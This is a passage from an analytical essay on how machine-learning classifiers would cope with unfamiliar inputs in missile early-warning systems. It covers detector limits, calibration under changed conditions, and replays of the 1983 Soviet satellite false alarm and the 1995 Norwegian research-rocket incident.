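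An unknown class can also produce the same measurements as a known one. For example, a research rocket's radar track might match a missile's for the first few minutes. A program could tell the two apart only with more information, such as a longer track. It would also need more information to distinguish a real attack from an exercise that simulates one perfectly.

A network's internal representations of two kinds of input can also overlap when the inputs themselves do not. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Dogs and cats look different in photographs, but training had not required the features that separate them, and the network's representations of the two largely overlapped. A detector using those representations rated a random picture of a dog as less familiar than a random picture of a known class only 54 per cent of the time, when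 guessing would give 50 per cent.

### Calibration when conditions change

A known class can also appear under new conditions, such as a missile seen through haze or by an ageing detector. Engineers usually measure calibration on data like the training data, and the result may not hold when conditions change. To measure it, they group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were right. The average gap, weighted by group size, is the expected calibration error. A classifier that is 90 per cent confident every time and right 60 per cent of the time has an expected calibration error of 0.30.

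In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image networks on four collections of satellite and aerial images, to which they added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. Average accuracy fell from 84 per cent on clean images to 34 per cent at the third level of cloud and 15 per cent at the fifth. Confidence fell much less. The calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged less than 0.04 on clean images. At the heaviest level of cloud it ranged from 0.32 to 0.82, depending on the network, and almost all of the networks were overconfident.

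How well calibrated the networks were on clean images did not predict which would be best calibrated under cloud. The rank correlation between calibration on clean images and at the third level of cloud was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Networks trained on satellite or aerial images also had a larger calibration error at that level than networks trained on ordinary photographs (0.40 versus 0.24).

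Standard remedies did little. Temperature scaling, fitted on clean images, left the satellite networks' error at 0.40. Averaging five classifiers reduced the error somewhat at the third level of cloud but increased it for one network at the fifth. Another method, a Gaussian process, roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

The clouds in this experiment were simulated. The researchers also trained only a simple final layer on top of fixed networks, and full retraining might have given better results. At the fifth level, cloud covers the whole image, so no classifier could be expected to identify much, but a well-calibrated one would have had low confidence.

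### How detectors look for unfamiliar inputs

Engineers can add a detector, a calculation that rates how familiar an input is, and pass the least familiar inputs to a person. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax score as its rating. It would fail in the worked example because the missile launch and the unfamiliar source both score 0.94.

The energy score uses the raw numbers before softmax discards their overall level. In one common form, it is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. That gives 4.1 for the launch in the example and −3.9 for the unfamiliar source. But the method works only when unfamiliar inputs produce low raw numbers, and some do not. In the ReLU example, the energy score at a factor of 50 would be 25, so the extreme input would seem much more familiar than an ordinary launch.

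Other detectors use features, the numbers that a network calculates just before the raw class numbers. These detectors measure how far an input's features lie from the average for the nearest known class. The Mahalanobis distance, a popular choice, accounts for how much each feature normally varies. If one feature typically varies by 2 units and another by 0.1, a deviation of 1 unit is ordinary in the first and extreme in the second.

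Distance in feature space detects unfamiliar inputs only if the network has learned features that separate them from the known classes, and if irrelevant features do not obscure the difference. Li and colleagues found that keeping only the most useful combinations of features improved Mahalanobis detectors by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they had to look at the unfamiliar images to choose those combinations, and the best choice for one set of images made detection worse on others.

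An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately on the same task. The networks should agree where the training data determine the answer, so disagreement can be a sign of an unfamiliar input. However, they disagree only about which known class fits best, so they can agree on an input that fits none of the classes. With unlimited data on the known classes, they would all converge on the same answers, even for unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues observed this effect with a related method, which became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data.

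Their broader objection is that all these detectors measure something other than unfamiliarity. A classifier is uncertain about a familiar photograph that shows several known objects at once, but confident about an unfamiliar object that happens to have the features of a known one. In missile warning, such a detector might refer a faint but ordinary launch to a person and let a bright, unfamiliar source through without review.

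### What theory rules out

Better detectors cannot remove the problem entirely. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that a program cannot always learn to detect unfamiliar inputs from familiar examples alone. Learning here means that, as the number of examples grows, the program's error approaches the lowest possible for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar data under consideration. This is impossible if the combinations are unrestricted, because familiar and unfamiliar data may overlap.

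Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detection can remain unlearnable even without overlap, whatever kind of program one uses and even under a weaker definition of learning. This is because infinitely many boundaries fit any finite set of examples. If all recorded fires have a brightness of 10, 20 or 30 units, the recordings alone do not determine whether a reading of 25 comes from another fire or from something new.

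An assumption about the unfamiliar data can fill this gap. Suppose engineers know that every unfamiliar source differs from every familiar one by more than 5 units. A detector can then accept any reading within 5 units of a recorded example and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar source, and it will wrongly reject fewer familiar ones as more examples are recorded. Garov and Chaudhuri proved that detection is learnable with this kind of separation, and also when the familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap and vary smoothly enough. They suggest that detectors may work in practice because real data often have properties like these.

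Fang and colleagues also found favourable cases, such as images that clearly differ from the familiar ones in both content and style, but they concluded that nobody should expect a detector to work everywhere. Ordinary fully connected networks can learn to detect all non-overlapping data only if the number of possible inputs is finite. A digital sensor meets that condition, but even a patch of 10 by 10 pixels with 256 brightness levels has about 10^241 possible readings, far too many to record.

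Any detector that reduces each input to a single score has a further limit. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) builds on an earlier proof that, under mild conditions, some unfamiliar source of inputs will produce exactly the same distribution of scores as the familiar data, so the detector can do no better than chance at telling the two apart.

To calculate the probability that a signal comes from an unknown source using Bayes' rule, engineers need to know how often unknown sources produce such signals. A program that models only familiar data cannot supply that figure, so the builders of a warning classifier would have to make an assumption about events nobody has recorded. Physics would probably be a better basis for that assumption than the training data.

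### How well detectors perform

Recent tests usually set the detector's threshold so that it accepts 95 per cent of familiar images, then count how many unfamiliar ones it also accepts. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) presents an unusually hard test of this kind. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and some of its labels are wrong. The researchers found 655 photographs in it that belong to none of the classes, including one of a fish called a Denison barb that was labelled as an electric ray.

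Researchers combined eight networks with 21 detectors. Even the best combination accepted 64 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs as familiar. For one of the networks, the results depended heavily on the choice of test.

| Unfamiliar images | Share accepted as familiar |
|---|---|
| Plants | 1.2% |
| NINCO, a set checked by hand for known classes | 16.9% |
| ImageNet-OOD, another checked set | 18.8% |
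| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% |

These figures overstate how well the detectors would perform in a real warning system, because each row shows only the best result among the 21 on that test. Operators would have to choose a detector before knowing what the unfamiliar event would be.

The labels "near" and "far" can mislead. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) examined four collections that researchers had long used as far inputs for ImageNet. One contained an igloo photograph that was also in ImageNet. By one measure of visual similarity, 95 per cent of the familiar images passed a threshold, and so did at least 93.7 per cent of the images in each collection. A good result on a "far" test may therefore be weak evidence of performance on inputs that really are far from the training data.

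There are fewer results for sensors closer to those of a warning system. *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes a network that identifies targets from radar range profiles, which record the strength of the echo along a target's length. Under simultaneous jamming, it identified 96.3 per cent of known targets correctly, and its detector gave a random known target a higher familiarity score than a random unknown one about 90.5 per cent of the time. The second figure is good, but the network had only three known classes, and the figure does not show how many unknown targets would be accepted as known at a particular threshold.

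In *RS-OOD*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) considered existing detectors of unfamiliar inputs, and the tests for them, poorly suited to satellite images, partly because data are scarce and scenes vary widely in scale. In *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, Ekim and Tadesse (2024) trained a detector on a network's internal activity and matched the best existing methods across 17 test setups. Their method needs a sample of data from the new conditions, which can be unlabelled. Engineers could collect one for a new region or season, but not for a harmless event that has never happened before.

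### What large pretrained models have improved

Optimists can point out that much of the evidence for this overconfidence comes from networks trained on narrow datasets. Developers now usually start with a model pretrained on a very large and varied set of images, then adapt it to the task. Fewer inputs are entirely new to such a model, and it has learned many features that the task alone would not have required.

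*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models stayed far better calibrated than older ones on images that differed from their training data. On one new set of test photographs, they were better calibrated than on the original set. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) found that classifiers adapted from large pretrained models were also substantially better calibrated under changed conditions, and attributed the gain to pretraining rather than model size. Using some unrelated images when adjusting their confidence scores improved calibration further.

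The most encouraging result comes from the hard test by Rozumnyi and colleagues, who also tested eight vision-language models, which compare an image with written descriptions. Given only the names of the 1,000 known classes, the best of these models accepted 72 per cent of the unfamiliar photographs. The researchers then added names of other things the photographs might show, and flagged any image that matched those names too well. The lowest acceptance rate fell to 51 per cent when a language model wrote the added names, and to 6 per cent when the added names were the correct ones for the unfamiliar objects.

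These models had therefore already learned to distinguish most of the unfamiliar objects and lacked only the right list of alternatives. If the same were true of missile warning, engineers could greatly improve a classifier by listing as many harmless causes as possible before an incident. But the list would have to include the right cause, and the gap between 51 and 6 per cent shows how much that can matter.

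These gains also may not extend fully to infrared and radar data. The satellite networks that Lehmann and colleagues tested were pretrained too, and still became badly overconfident. *ThermEval* (2026) found that vision-language models of every size consistently failed at basic reasoning about thermal images and at estimating temperatures from them, and attributed this to weak grounding in thermal signals. A military could pretrain a model on its own infrared archive and might get much better results. But the archive would contain mostly ordinary events, so the model would be less likely to have seen something like the next unexpected event than one trained on billions of varied photographs.

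### What abstention costs

A classifier can abstain on some cases to reduce its error rate on the rest, but this lowers its coverage, the share of cases it answers. Suppose it makes 50 errors in 1,000 familiar cases, and 35 of them are among the 100 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If it abstains on those 100, its coverage falls to 90 per cent and its error rate falls from 5 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

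Abstaining on the lowest-scoring cases helps only if wrong answers tend to have lower scores than right ones. Suppose conditions change, the classifier gets 660 of 1,000 cases wrong, and its scores are now unrelated to whether its answers are right. Abstaining on the lowest 100 then removes about 66 errors, and the error rate stays at about 66 per cent. Lehmann and colleagues found that the benefit of abstaining on the least confident tenth of cases shrank towards zero as the images got worse. For a few networks under heavy sensor noise, abstaining slightly increased the error rate.

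Using a detector's rating instead of the classifier's score to decide when to abstain can help, but people then have to review some routine events. At the usual setting, a detector refers 5 per cent of familiar cases to a person. At the Space Force's pace of roughly 6,500 tracks a month, that would be about 325 routine events a month. A stricter threshold would catch more unfamiliar sources, but each additional percentage point of familiar cases referred would add 65 events a month.

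## Sunlight reflected from clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight Moscow time on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite system reported missiles rising from the United States. The likely cause was sunlight, which the designers had tried hard to keep out of the sensors. A sensor classifier would therefore have had to process a kind of light that was probably missing from its training data.

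### How the satellites kept sunlight out

The Oko satellites followed long elliptical orbits that carried them high over northern Europe, where they viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. Podvig calculated that a satellite could detect a missile's plume against black space only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Each satellite spent about six hours a day in that position.

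The grazing view also meant sunlight reflected from the ground or low clouds had to cross a long stretch of the lower atmosphere before reaching the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe the designers exploited this by fitting a filter that passed only a narrow infrared band, near either 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust radiate strongly at 2.7 micrometres, and the hot carbon dioxide also radiates strongly at 4.3. Cold air absorbs both wavelengths, as well as those the American satellites used.

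The absorbing air also hides the missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres at 2.7 micrometres, or 30 to 40 kilometres at 4.3. High clouds can reach 10 kilometres or more, so they may be just high enough to be visible at the shorter wavelength. If clouds caused the false alarm, the satellites probably used the shorter wavelength, but this is an inference, and Forden and colleagues do not choose between the two wavelengths.

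### What probably went wrong

Forden and colleagues reconstructed the event from the orbit of Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, which was nearing the highest point of its path. They suggest that scattered high clouds lay over Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, above most of the air that would have absorbed the reflected sunlight, though they call the presence of the clouds a guess. Clouds usually scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the autumn equinox the Sun, the missile field and the satellite could line up so that the clouds reflected many times more light towards the sensor, as a mirror would.

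This reconstruction is compatible with the software fault that the Soviet commission reportedly found. Podvig's 2002 history adds that the software could not handle reflections of the Sun. In that case, the software would have received a strong reflection as input and misclassified it as a plume.

The exact geometry is less certain, because shortly after midnight in Moscow was early afternoon in Montana, with the Sun about 40 degrees above the horizon. A flat mirror reflects light upwards at the angle at which it arrived, so flat clouds over Malmstrom would have sent the light well above a satellite only 12 degrees up. Engineers express the mismatch as a glint angle, which is zero for a perfect mirror reflection:

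cos(glint angle) = cos θ_v cos θ_s − sin θ_v sin θ_s cos φ

Here θ_v and θ_s are the angles of the satellite and the Sun from the vertical, and φ is the difference between their compass directions. With the Sun 50 degrees from the vertical and the satellite at least 78, the glint angle is at least 28 degrees. This calculation uses only the time of day and Podvig's 12-degree limit, and the published reconstruction does not address the problem. Cloud surfaces tilted by about 14 degrees could have reflected sunlight to the satellite, as could flat clouds farther north, where the Sun was lower and the satellite higher. Reflected sunlight remains the best explanation, but it is doubtful that the reflection came from level clouds directly over Malmstrom.

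### The alarm and the checks that followed

The satellites sent essentially all their raw data to the ground, where a computer processed them. According to Podvig, an algorithm classified the signal as a missile launch. A few minutes later it reported several more, which raised the warning to "missile attack". The final count was five. The alarm went automatically to the command centre of the early-warning army and apparently on to the General Staff.

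The crew at Serpukhov-15 checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction. If the reconstruction is right, nothing had broken, and the system was applying its normal rules to reflected sunlight, which those rules did not cover.

The duty officer's console also showed the highest level of reliability, according to Chatham House, a policy institute in London. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system accepted it.

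Operators could also look at a picture from the satellite. Podvig's 2002 history describes several smaller telescopes on each satellite, which most likely gave a wide view in infrared and visible light. The picture did not confirm a launch, which was one of Petrov's reasons for reporting the alarm as false. But he told the BBC that the rules required him to base the decision on the computer's output and treated the operators who viewed the picture only as support.

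The Chatham House account differs in stating that readings from other Oko satellites matched the warning and that bad weather prevented a visual check. A mirror-like reflection would reach one satellite and miss another, so it is hard to reconcile with agreement between satellites. If several satellites did agree, an error in their shared software would be a more likely cause. Both accounts rest largely on interviews and memoirs, and no public document settles which is correct.

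### What the archive could have contained

The period training set ends on 25 September 1983. It would have contained few recordings of the missile fields, and very few made in autumn.

Until early 1981, the Soviet Union kept its experimental satellites where they could not observe the operational missile bases. Podvig thinks they were probably watching test launches from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. In February and March 1981, controllers moved the four satellites then in orbit to cover the bases. The military accepted the system for service in December 1982. By September 1983, the archive therefore covered the missile fields for about two and a half years, with only two autumns, those of 1981 and 1982.

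Even those two autumns did not reproduce the conditions of 1983. Podvig's figures imply that each satellite returned to the same viewing position about 4.5 minutes earlier each day, which adds up over a year to a full day plus about three and a half hours. In September 1982, Cosmos 1382 would therefore have reached its September 1983 position three and a half hours later in the day, when the Sun was lower. A satellite in a neighbouring orbit might have come closer to the 1983 conditions.

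The right clouds also had to be present. Suppose, for illustration, that the lighting was right on five days each autumn and that suitable clouds appeared on one day in 20. Two autumns would then have a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95^10) of containing at least one such reflection, and ten autumns would have a 92 per cent chance. More recordings from June would not help. If the archive lacked strong autumn reflections, testing on a random part of it would not reveal the gap, because the test data would lack them too.

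Other evidence suggests that the reflection was new. Forden writes in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* that this may have been the first such alignment since the system became operational. In *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the PIR Center, a Russian research institute, the retired general Vasily Lata explains that the officers on duty had no experience with the new system and could not have expected such an effect. A similar reflection in 1982 would probably have raised an alarm, unless the software had changed in the meantime.

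The designers knew that sunlight could cause trouble, and they gave the satellites overlapping periods of watch partly so that direct sunlight or reflections from clouds would be less likely to blind all of them at once. Blinding would hide a real missile, but the light in 1983 looked like one. The archive may therefore have contained weaker reflections, correctly labelled "no rocket". The satellites had more chances to record a reflection if it did not depend on the equinox, and the time of day suggests it may not have.

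### The replay with data from before the incident

On the period run, the sensor classifier would probably have confirmed a missile. The filter and the grazing view kept most sunlight out of the recordings, so nearly all strong signals from the edge of the Earth would have come from missiles, real or simulated. Training would therefore have rewarded the classifier for relying on brightness, and the better the optics usually worked, the fewer examples it would have had of their failures. Learned classifiers can also give high scores to unfamiliar inputs, so the 0.9 threshold might not have made it abstain.

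Movement is the best reason to expect a different verdict. A missile climbs out of the atmosphere and travels a long way in a few minutes, while a cloud hardly moves. The sensor classifier receives successive readings, so it could have learned this difference and rejected the reflection for a sound reason. But the people who wrote the Soviet algorithm also knew that missiles move, and the signal still passed the algorithm's checks. That suggests the data resembled a missile in more than brightness. However, the commission's criticism of the software may mean that the data contained a clue the software did not use. The verdict is therefore "confirms", but less certainly than for the message classifier in 1979, and "abstains" is quite possible.

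The classifier might also have rejected the reflection for a bad reason. Its real missile examples would have come mostly from tests in California, while every real recording of Montana would have been labeled "no rocket". It might have learned that signals from Montana are harmless. It would then also have dismissed a real attack from the same base, so rejecting the reflection would not count as a pass. The builders could prevent this error by inserting simulated missiles into recordings of Montana, but that would again make brightness a reliable clue in training.

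The picture that failed to confirm the launch would not have helped, because the sensor classifier does not receive it.

The radars could not have helped the fusion classifier for about 15 minutes. Five missiles from an operational base also fit neither a simulated attack with hundreds of missiles nor a routine test launch, so the classifier would probably have abstained. It might have rejected the alarm if another satellite was watching the same area and detected nothing. Podvig found that more than one satellite covered the missile fields for most of the day. No account describes what the other satellites recorded, apart from the claim that their readings matched.

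The message classifier would have received only the processed warning. A real attack with five missiles could have produced the same message, so the classifier would probably have confirmed the alarm if its builders had simulated attacks that small. Otherwise, it might have abstained.

### The replay with today's data

Forden and colleagues noted in 2000 that Russia had changed the hardware and software to filter out such reflections and had collected more than 15 years of data on natural phenomena. The sensor classifier, trained on many labelled reflections including those of 1983, would probably reject the 1983 signal.

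Civil satellites that look for wildfires provide some measured evidence, because sunlight reflected from water or other bright surfaces can look like a fire in the infrared. Rötzer, Pörtge and colleagues (2026) explain in *On-Orbit Real-Time Wildfire Detection Under On-Board Constraints* that established fire-detection systems first look for spots hotter than their surroundings, then routinely apply handwritten rules to remove sun glint and hot ground.

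The researchers' own system uses a small neural network on nine commercial satellites. They trained and tested it on 839 scenes from August 2023 to August 2025, each containing at least one confirmed fire. Fires made up about 0.018 per cent of the valid training pixels. The best version scored 0.744 on a measure that combines the share of fires found with the share of alarms that were real, where 1 is perfect. In one scene, the network and an established American system both detected 103 groups of fires. The American system alone detected another 33, and the network alone detected another 3.

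Rötzer and colleagues report that sun glint remained a source of error because it can resemble a weak fire in the single uncalibrated infrared band, near 3.8 micrometres, that their network uses. They suggest adding other bands, the angles of the Sun and satellite, and data from regions and seasons that the training set covers poorly. The network also processes each image without using earlier ones.

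The sensor classifier receives successive readings and enough information to calculate the angles, which the fire network lacks, so it should recognise glint more easily. But engineers would have fewer examples to train it on. Air is fairly transparent near 3.8 micrometres, so fire satellites can collect many examples of reflections. In the bands that Forden and colleagues describe, the atmosphere removes most reflections, and the classifier needs to be trained on the few that get through.

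A classifier could also learn the wrong lesson from 1983 if every recording made under a certain Sun angle is labelled "no rocket". It may then dismiss everything that appears under that angle, including a missile, and an enemy who knew this could time an attack to match. To avoid the problem, the builders would need to insert simulated missiles into recordings of reflections, so that the classifier has to use movement or some other real difference. Its rejections would then count as sound, but only for reflections similar to those in the archive. A new satellite in a different orbit could receive sunlight at angles that no earlier recording contains.

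### Five detections from one cause

The system reported five launches, which would be much stronger evidence than one if the detections were independent. For example, if each had a likelihood ratio of 20, their combined ratio would be 20^5, or 3.2 million.

The false detections were not independent. Each involved the same Sun, satellite and software, so a fifth was more likely after four others than the first had been. Forden and colleagues suggest that the number of reported launches grew as different clouds began to reflect the light.

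The correct calculation multiplies the first ratio by the ratio for each later detection given the ones before it. If a real attack would certainly produce all five detections, and a false first detection would certainly lead to the other four, each later ratio is 1 and the total stays at 20.

The table shows some cases in between. Its last column uses the base rate from the earlier worked example, one attack in 14,700 evaluations. All the figures are illustrative.

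| Assumption about false detections | Likelihood ratio of all five | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| All are independent | 3.2 million | 99.5% |
| 1 in 100 has a shared cause that produces all five | 2,000 | 12% |
| Each is followed by another half the time | 320 | 2% |
| Each is followed by another 9 times in 10 | 30 | 0.2% |
| The first always leads to the other four | 20 | 0.1% |

In the second row, only 1 in 100 false detections comes from a shared cause, but that cause produces about 1,600 times as many false groups of five as independent errors do, because five independent errors in a row are so improbable. An engineer who had never observed a shared cause could easily leave it out and overstate the likelihood ratio by the same factor.

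The sensor classifier judges each event separately, so it could have returned "missile" five times with a score above 0.9. Any program that combined those scores as independent evidence would have reported near certainty. The Soviet algorithm also raised its warning level as detections accumulated, although its method for combining them is not public.

A simple precaution is to count all detections from one satellite within a few minutes as a single piece of evidence until another sensor reports. This would delay confirmation of a real attack. The delay could be shorter if the launches came from bases hundreds of kilometres apart, since one reflection would be less likely to cover them all.

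### A second viewing angle

A mirror-like reflection travels in one direction, so a satellite elsewhere should not detect it. In March 1984, six months after the false alarm, the Soviet Union launched Cosmos 1546 towards a geostationary orbit, in which a satellite stays above the same point on the equator. By May it was over the Atlantic at 24 degrees west. From there it viewed the missile fields at the same grazing angle as the other satellites, but from a different direction.

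Forden and colleagues interpret this satellite as a response to the false alarm and as support for their explanation. The timing is consistent with that, but the plan predates the false alarm. The Soviet Union had registered the position with the International Telecommunication Union in 1981 and had first expected to use it in 1982. The false alarm may still have hastened the launch or influenced the choice of satellite. The satellite also provided continuous backup when others failed.

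Whatever the motive, the second angle is valuable. If a detection by either of two satellites has a likelihood ratio of 20 and their errors are independent, detections by both have a combined ratio of 400. That is higher than the ratio for five detections from one satellite in the last three rows of the table. The absence of a report from the second satellite is also useful evidence. If it detects 95 per cent of launches in its view, it is about 20 times as likely to report nothing when there is no launch as when there is one. Its failure to report five launches should not count as five independent pieces of evidence, because a single fault could explain them all.

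The first geostationary satellites had the same basic design as the ones already in elliptical orbits. Viewing from a second angle could protect against a reflection that reached only one satellite, but if the same software processed both signals, a software error could still affect both. Sunrise and sunset were also a problem, because the Sun then came close to a satellite's line of sight. Forden and colleagues point out that with a satellite on each side of the United States, one would always have a clear view. The Soviet Union reserved a position on the Pacific side, but a satellite there could not have communicated with the control station near Moscow. Podvig found that by 2002 Russia had still not put a satellite in any of its eastern positions.

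## A research rocket that resembled a Trident missile, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar correctly detected a rocket, and the mistake was in judging its type and purpose. In the September 1983 alarm, the satellite had probably detected sunlight rather than a rocket.

The rocket was a four-stage Black Brant XII carrying scientific instruments. American and Norwegian scientists launched it from Andøya, an island off northern Norway, at about 06:24 Universal Time. According to NASA's *Sounding of the Cleft Ion Fountain Energization Region (SCIFER)*, they wanted to learn what drives a fountain of charged particles that rises thousands of miles from the upper atmosphere. The rocket flew north over Svalbard and reached nearly 1,500 kilometres. It passed through the view of the early-warning radar near Olenegorsk, on Russia's Kola Peninsula. The radar was a Hen House, a 1970s design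 that Podvig's *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch* (2003) called outdated.

Early news of the event was unreliable. According to Podvig, the Interfax news agency reported that missile defences had intercepted the rocket, then withdrew the story about an hour later. Russia had no such defences in the region.

### What the radar could detect

Olenegorsk is about 730 kilometres from Andøya, so the curvature of the Earth hid the first part of the flight. Ignoring the slight bending of radio waves in the air, the lowest height at which a radar can detect an object is

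h = R (1 / cos(d / R) − 1)

Here R is the Earth's radius, d is the distance along the ground, and the angle d / R is in radians. For a rocket above Andøya, h is about 42 kilometres. If the beam could not point lower than 2 degrees above the horizon, h would be nearly 70 kilometres.

Forden and colleagues compared the rest of the flight with that of a Trident, which has three stages. Everything that rose above the radar's horizon corresponded to a part of the Trident.

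| Part of the Black Brant XII | What happened to it | What it resembled |
|---|---|---|
| First and second stages | Fell away below the horizon | Nothing, because the radar could not detect them |
| Third stage | Burned out below the horizon, then coasted into view behind the rocket | A Trident's discarded first stage, at a similar distance and speed |
| Fourth stage | Climbed into view and burned out at about the same altitude as a Trident's second stage | A Trident's second stage in powered flight |
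| Nosecone | Separated from the rocket | A Trident's nosecone, at a similar altitude and speed |

A Black Brant is much smaller than a Trident, but the radar's resolution was too low to determine the size of the stages, so it measured only their position and speed (Wright 2015, *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*). Wright also writes that a Russian computer compared the data with a stored database and identified the rocket as a Trident. That is plausible, but he cites no Russian source for it.

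The radar crew saw the object separate into several sections, according to Frontline's *a close call*. This was weak evidence of a Trident, since any multi-stage rocket drops its used stages. If a Trident always sheds a stage and a nosecone at those heights, and a large research rocket does so half the time, the likelihood ratio for a Trident over a research rocket is only 2. The same observation would be overwhelming evidence for a Trident over a meteor, which sheds neither.

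### Why a rocket flying away from Russia caused alarm

A single missile heading north over the Arctic Ocean could not have been aimed at Moscow, but Forden and colleagues explain that the rocket's path crossed the route that missiles from the main American Minuteman fields would take to the city. A Trident on that path might have carried several warheads meant to explode at high altitude. Such explosions strip electrons from the thin air, and the free electrons absorb and bend radio waves, so radars cannot track objects behind the affected region.

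Russia would then have been unable to judge the size of an attack by land-based missiles, or by other Tridents in the North Atlantic. Common Dreams' *How a Nuclear Near-Miss in '95 Would Be a Disaster Today* (2015) argues that Russian officers had to assume the worst, that submarines had already launched many more warheads that were still below the radar horizon. "Had to" is too strong, because the officers concluded within about ten minutes that no attack was under way. But the theory explains why one missile mattered to a system that, according to Podvig, existed to detect massive attacks and could not deal with an isolated launch.

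The day after the launch, President Yeltsin said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time to consult his generals and follow the rocket (The Moscow Times, *Yeltsin Used Hot Line to Track Path Of Missile*). Podvig doubts this because no disinterested source has confirmed that anyone activated the suitcase terminals on the day of the launch, and some evidence suggests that Yeltsin was shown how one worked the day after.

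### Existence, type and purpose

A warning officer has to judge whether there is a rocket, what type it is and what it is for. Radar gives strong evidence that a rocket exists, because few other things climb so fast. It gives weaker evidence of the type, since different rockets can fly at similar speeds and altitudes. It gives hardly any evidence of the purpose, because a Trident on a test flight and one carrying a warhead can follow the same path. A predicted landing point helps to rule out an attack on a city, but not an explosion high above the ground meant to blind radar.

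Two American cases show errors at other points in this sequence. On 3 October 1979, the Mount Hebo radar picked up an old rocket body, which the system mistook for a missile. The object was real, but nobody had launched anything. Objects in low orbit move at nearly 8 kilometres a second, almost parallel to the ground, while a submarine-launched missile climbs more steeply and slowly. Old rocket bodies also fall out of orbit often, so a sensor classifier at Mount Hebo would have had many examples to learn from and would probably have returned "no rocket".

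The other case is the Kuril launch of 15 March 1980. Hart and Goldwater identify the four missiles as SS-N-6 submarine missiles, fired for troop training. A sensor classifier would have correctly labelled them as missiles. The problem was that one missile's "fan" extended as far as Oregon, more than 6,000 kilometres from the Kurils, while Western estimates gave the SS-N-6 a range of about 3,000 kilometres at most. If NORAD's computers had had information on the missile's type and used it to limit the fan, the missile would have seemed much less threatening, though the public record does not show what information they had at the time.

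| Event | Was there a launch? | What type of object? | What was it for? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1979, Mount Hebo | Reported a launch when there was none | Mistook an old rocket body for a missile | Does not arise |
| March 1980, Kuril Islands | Correct | Correctly treated as a missile | Unclear until officers knew where it was heading |
| January 1995, Andøya | Correct | Apparently mistook a research rocket for a Trident | Radar had no data on this |

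### A track inside a known class

In the period run, the training data for a sensor classifier at Olenegorsk end on 24 January 1995. The classifier's Trident examples would have been simulated, because the United States tests those missiles far from the Kola Peninsula. Soviet engineers had used at least one American missile trajectory to calibrate their system, which processed it as real in March 1979.

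The "other rocket" examples would have included space launchers and earlier flights from Andøya. There had been more than 600 flights from Andøya, but Forden describes the Black Brant XII as the largest research rocket launched from the island up to then. The smaller rockets would have flown lower or more slowly, and some may never have risen above the radar's horizon. A large, fast, multi-stage rocket from the Norwegian Sea would therefore nearly always have been a missile in the training data. The classifier would probably have returned "missile" with a score above 0.9, so the verdict is "confirms".

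A detector for unfamiliar inputs would probably not have changed this. Sorting inputs into known classes while rejecting unknown ones is called open-set recognition, which *Known Meets Unknown* (2025) defines formally. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) describes a typical rejection rule, from a system designed to recognise drones by their radio signals. The system rejects a signal as unknown if its Mahalanobis distance from the nearest known class is at least three standard deviations above that class's average distance.

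Suppose the program uses three independent features of a Trident's track: speed, altitude and the distance to the trailing stage. If each follows a bell curve, real Tridents have an average distance of 1.60 with a standard deviation of 0.67, so the rejection threshold is 3.62. Now suppose the Black Brant differs from the average Trident by 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 standard deviations. Its distance is

√(0.5² + 1.0² + 0.8²) = 1.37

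The research rocket is therefore closer to the centre of the class than the average Trident is. To reject it, engineers would have to lower the threshold below 1.37, which would also make the program reject about 60 per cent of real Tridents.

Most simulated attacks would head towards Russia, but builders who took seriously Russian planners' fear of a blinding shot would also have simulated missiles on a path like the rocket's. Without those simulations, the classifier might have abstained or returned "other rocket" because of the rocket's direction. It would then have been equally likely to dismiss a real blinding shot, so the rejection would not have counted as a pass.

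A longer track could have given the classifier better evidence that the rocket was not a missile. The Black Brant's last motor burned out at about the altitude where a Trident finishes using its second stage. A Trident would normally then fire its third stage and accelerate again, while the research rocket could only coast. Forden and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the published comparison. The score for "missile" might therefore have fallen after the alarm had sounded, though perhaps not far, because a missile on a short flight might not need all the power of its third stage.

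The other two classifiers would have been less certain. The fusion classifier would also have received data from the satellites, which covered the American missile fields but not the submarines' patrol areas. Suppose half of all attacks that begin with a blinding shot involve land-based missiles already in flight, and the satellites detect those 95 per cent of the time. The satellites would then detect nothing in about 53 per cent of such attacks, so the absence of a detection would only roughly halve the odds of an attack. If the builders had simulated blinding shots, the fusion classifier would probably have abstained. If they had not, it might well have returned "launch without attack".

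The message classifier would have received little more than a warning level. Podvig gives "a single target", "a group of targets" and "a massive launch" as examples of the levels the Soviet system could report. A single target could be the start of an attack or a stray test, so the classifier would probably have abstained.

### Published tests on rocket tracks

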